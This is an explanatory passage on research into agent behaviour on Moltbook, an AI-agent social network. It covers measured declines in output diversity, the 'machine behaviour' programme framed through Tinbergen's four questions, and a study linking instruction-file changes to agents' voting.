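Lai and colleagues followed Moltbook for longer, collecting 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents up to mid-June 2026. They measured how much each agent's texts from the same week differed from one another, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. Agents' scores fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores did not.

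Agents also became more like one another, but the average difference between them fell by only about 0.002 a week, and just 45 per cent of the agents tracked for at least four weeks showed the trend. The change within each agent was clearer. That change could happen without social influence, for instance if an agent kept returning to its own earlier notes.

The researchers found one sign that agents influenced each other. In weeks when a community had more agents with unusually varied and distinctive output, the other agents' posts were slightly more diverse too. A rise of one percentage point in the share of such agents went with a rise of about a third of one per cent in the others' diversity. The researchers acknowledge that something else, such as a new topic, could have caused both.

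### Moltbook as machine behaviour

This research belongs to a programme that Rahwan and colleagues named "machine behaviour" in 2019. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes them, it studies intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioral patterns and ecology". They modelled it on the study of animals, where the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had distinguished four questions about any behaviour. On Moltbook, these could be:

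- **Mechanism:** What makes an agent post at a given moment? The answer includes the checklist, the owner's files and the language model.
- **Development:** How does an agent's behaviour change during its lifetime? Lai and colleagues' weekly measurements address this.
- **Function:** What does the behaviour achieve, and for whom? A post that advertises a cryptocurrency may benefit the owner without informing any other agent.
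- **Evolution:** How do behaviours spread or disappear across the population? Copying, changes in instructions and the departure of agents could all contribute.

The main objection to the programme is Braitenberg's point that the same outward behaviour can have different inner causes. Shalizi and Thomas proved a version of this for social networks. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) gives an example with simulated animals. Programmers can make them gather in groups by writing simple rules for how they interact, but the paper's agents learned to group without those rules.

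Supporters mostly present behavioural research as a complement to studying a system's internals, as *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) does. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (March 2026) pointed out that earlier studies of Moltbook had not traced the patterns they found to how the agents were built.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether Moltbook's instruction files explained some patterns in agents' behaviour by recovering 41 archived copies and comparing changes in the files with changes in behaviour. They found that agents ignored encouragement to do something until it became an explicit step. The instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts but didn't include voting in the checklist, and 97.3 per cent of the 6.7 million comments had no upvotes. The lack of votes was therefore not necessarily a sign of indifference.
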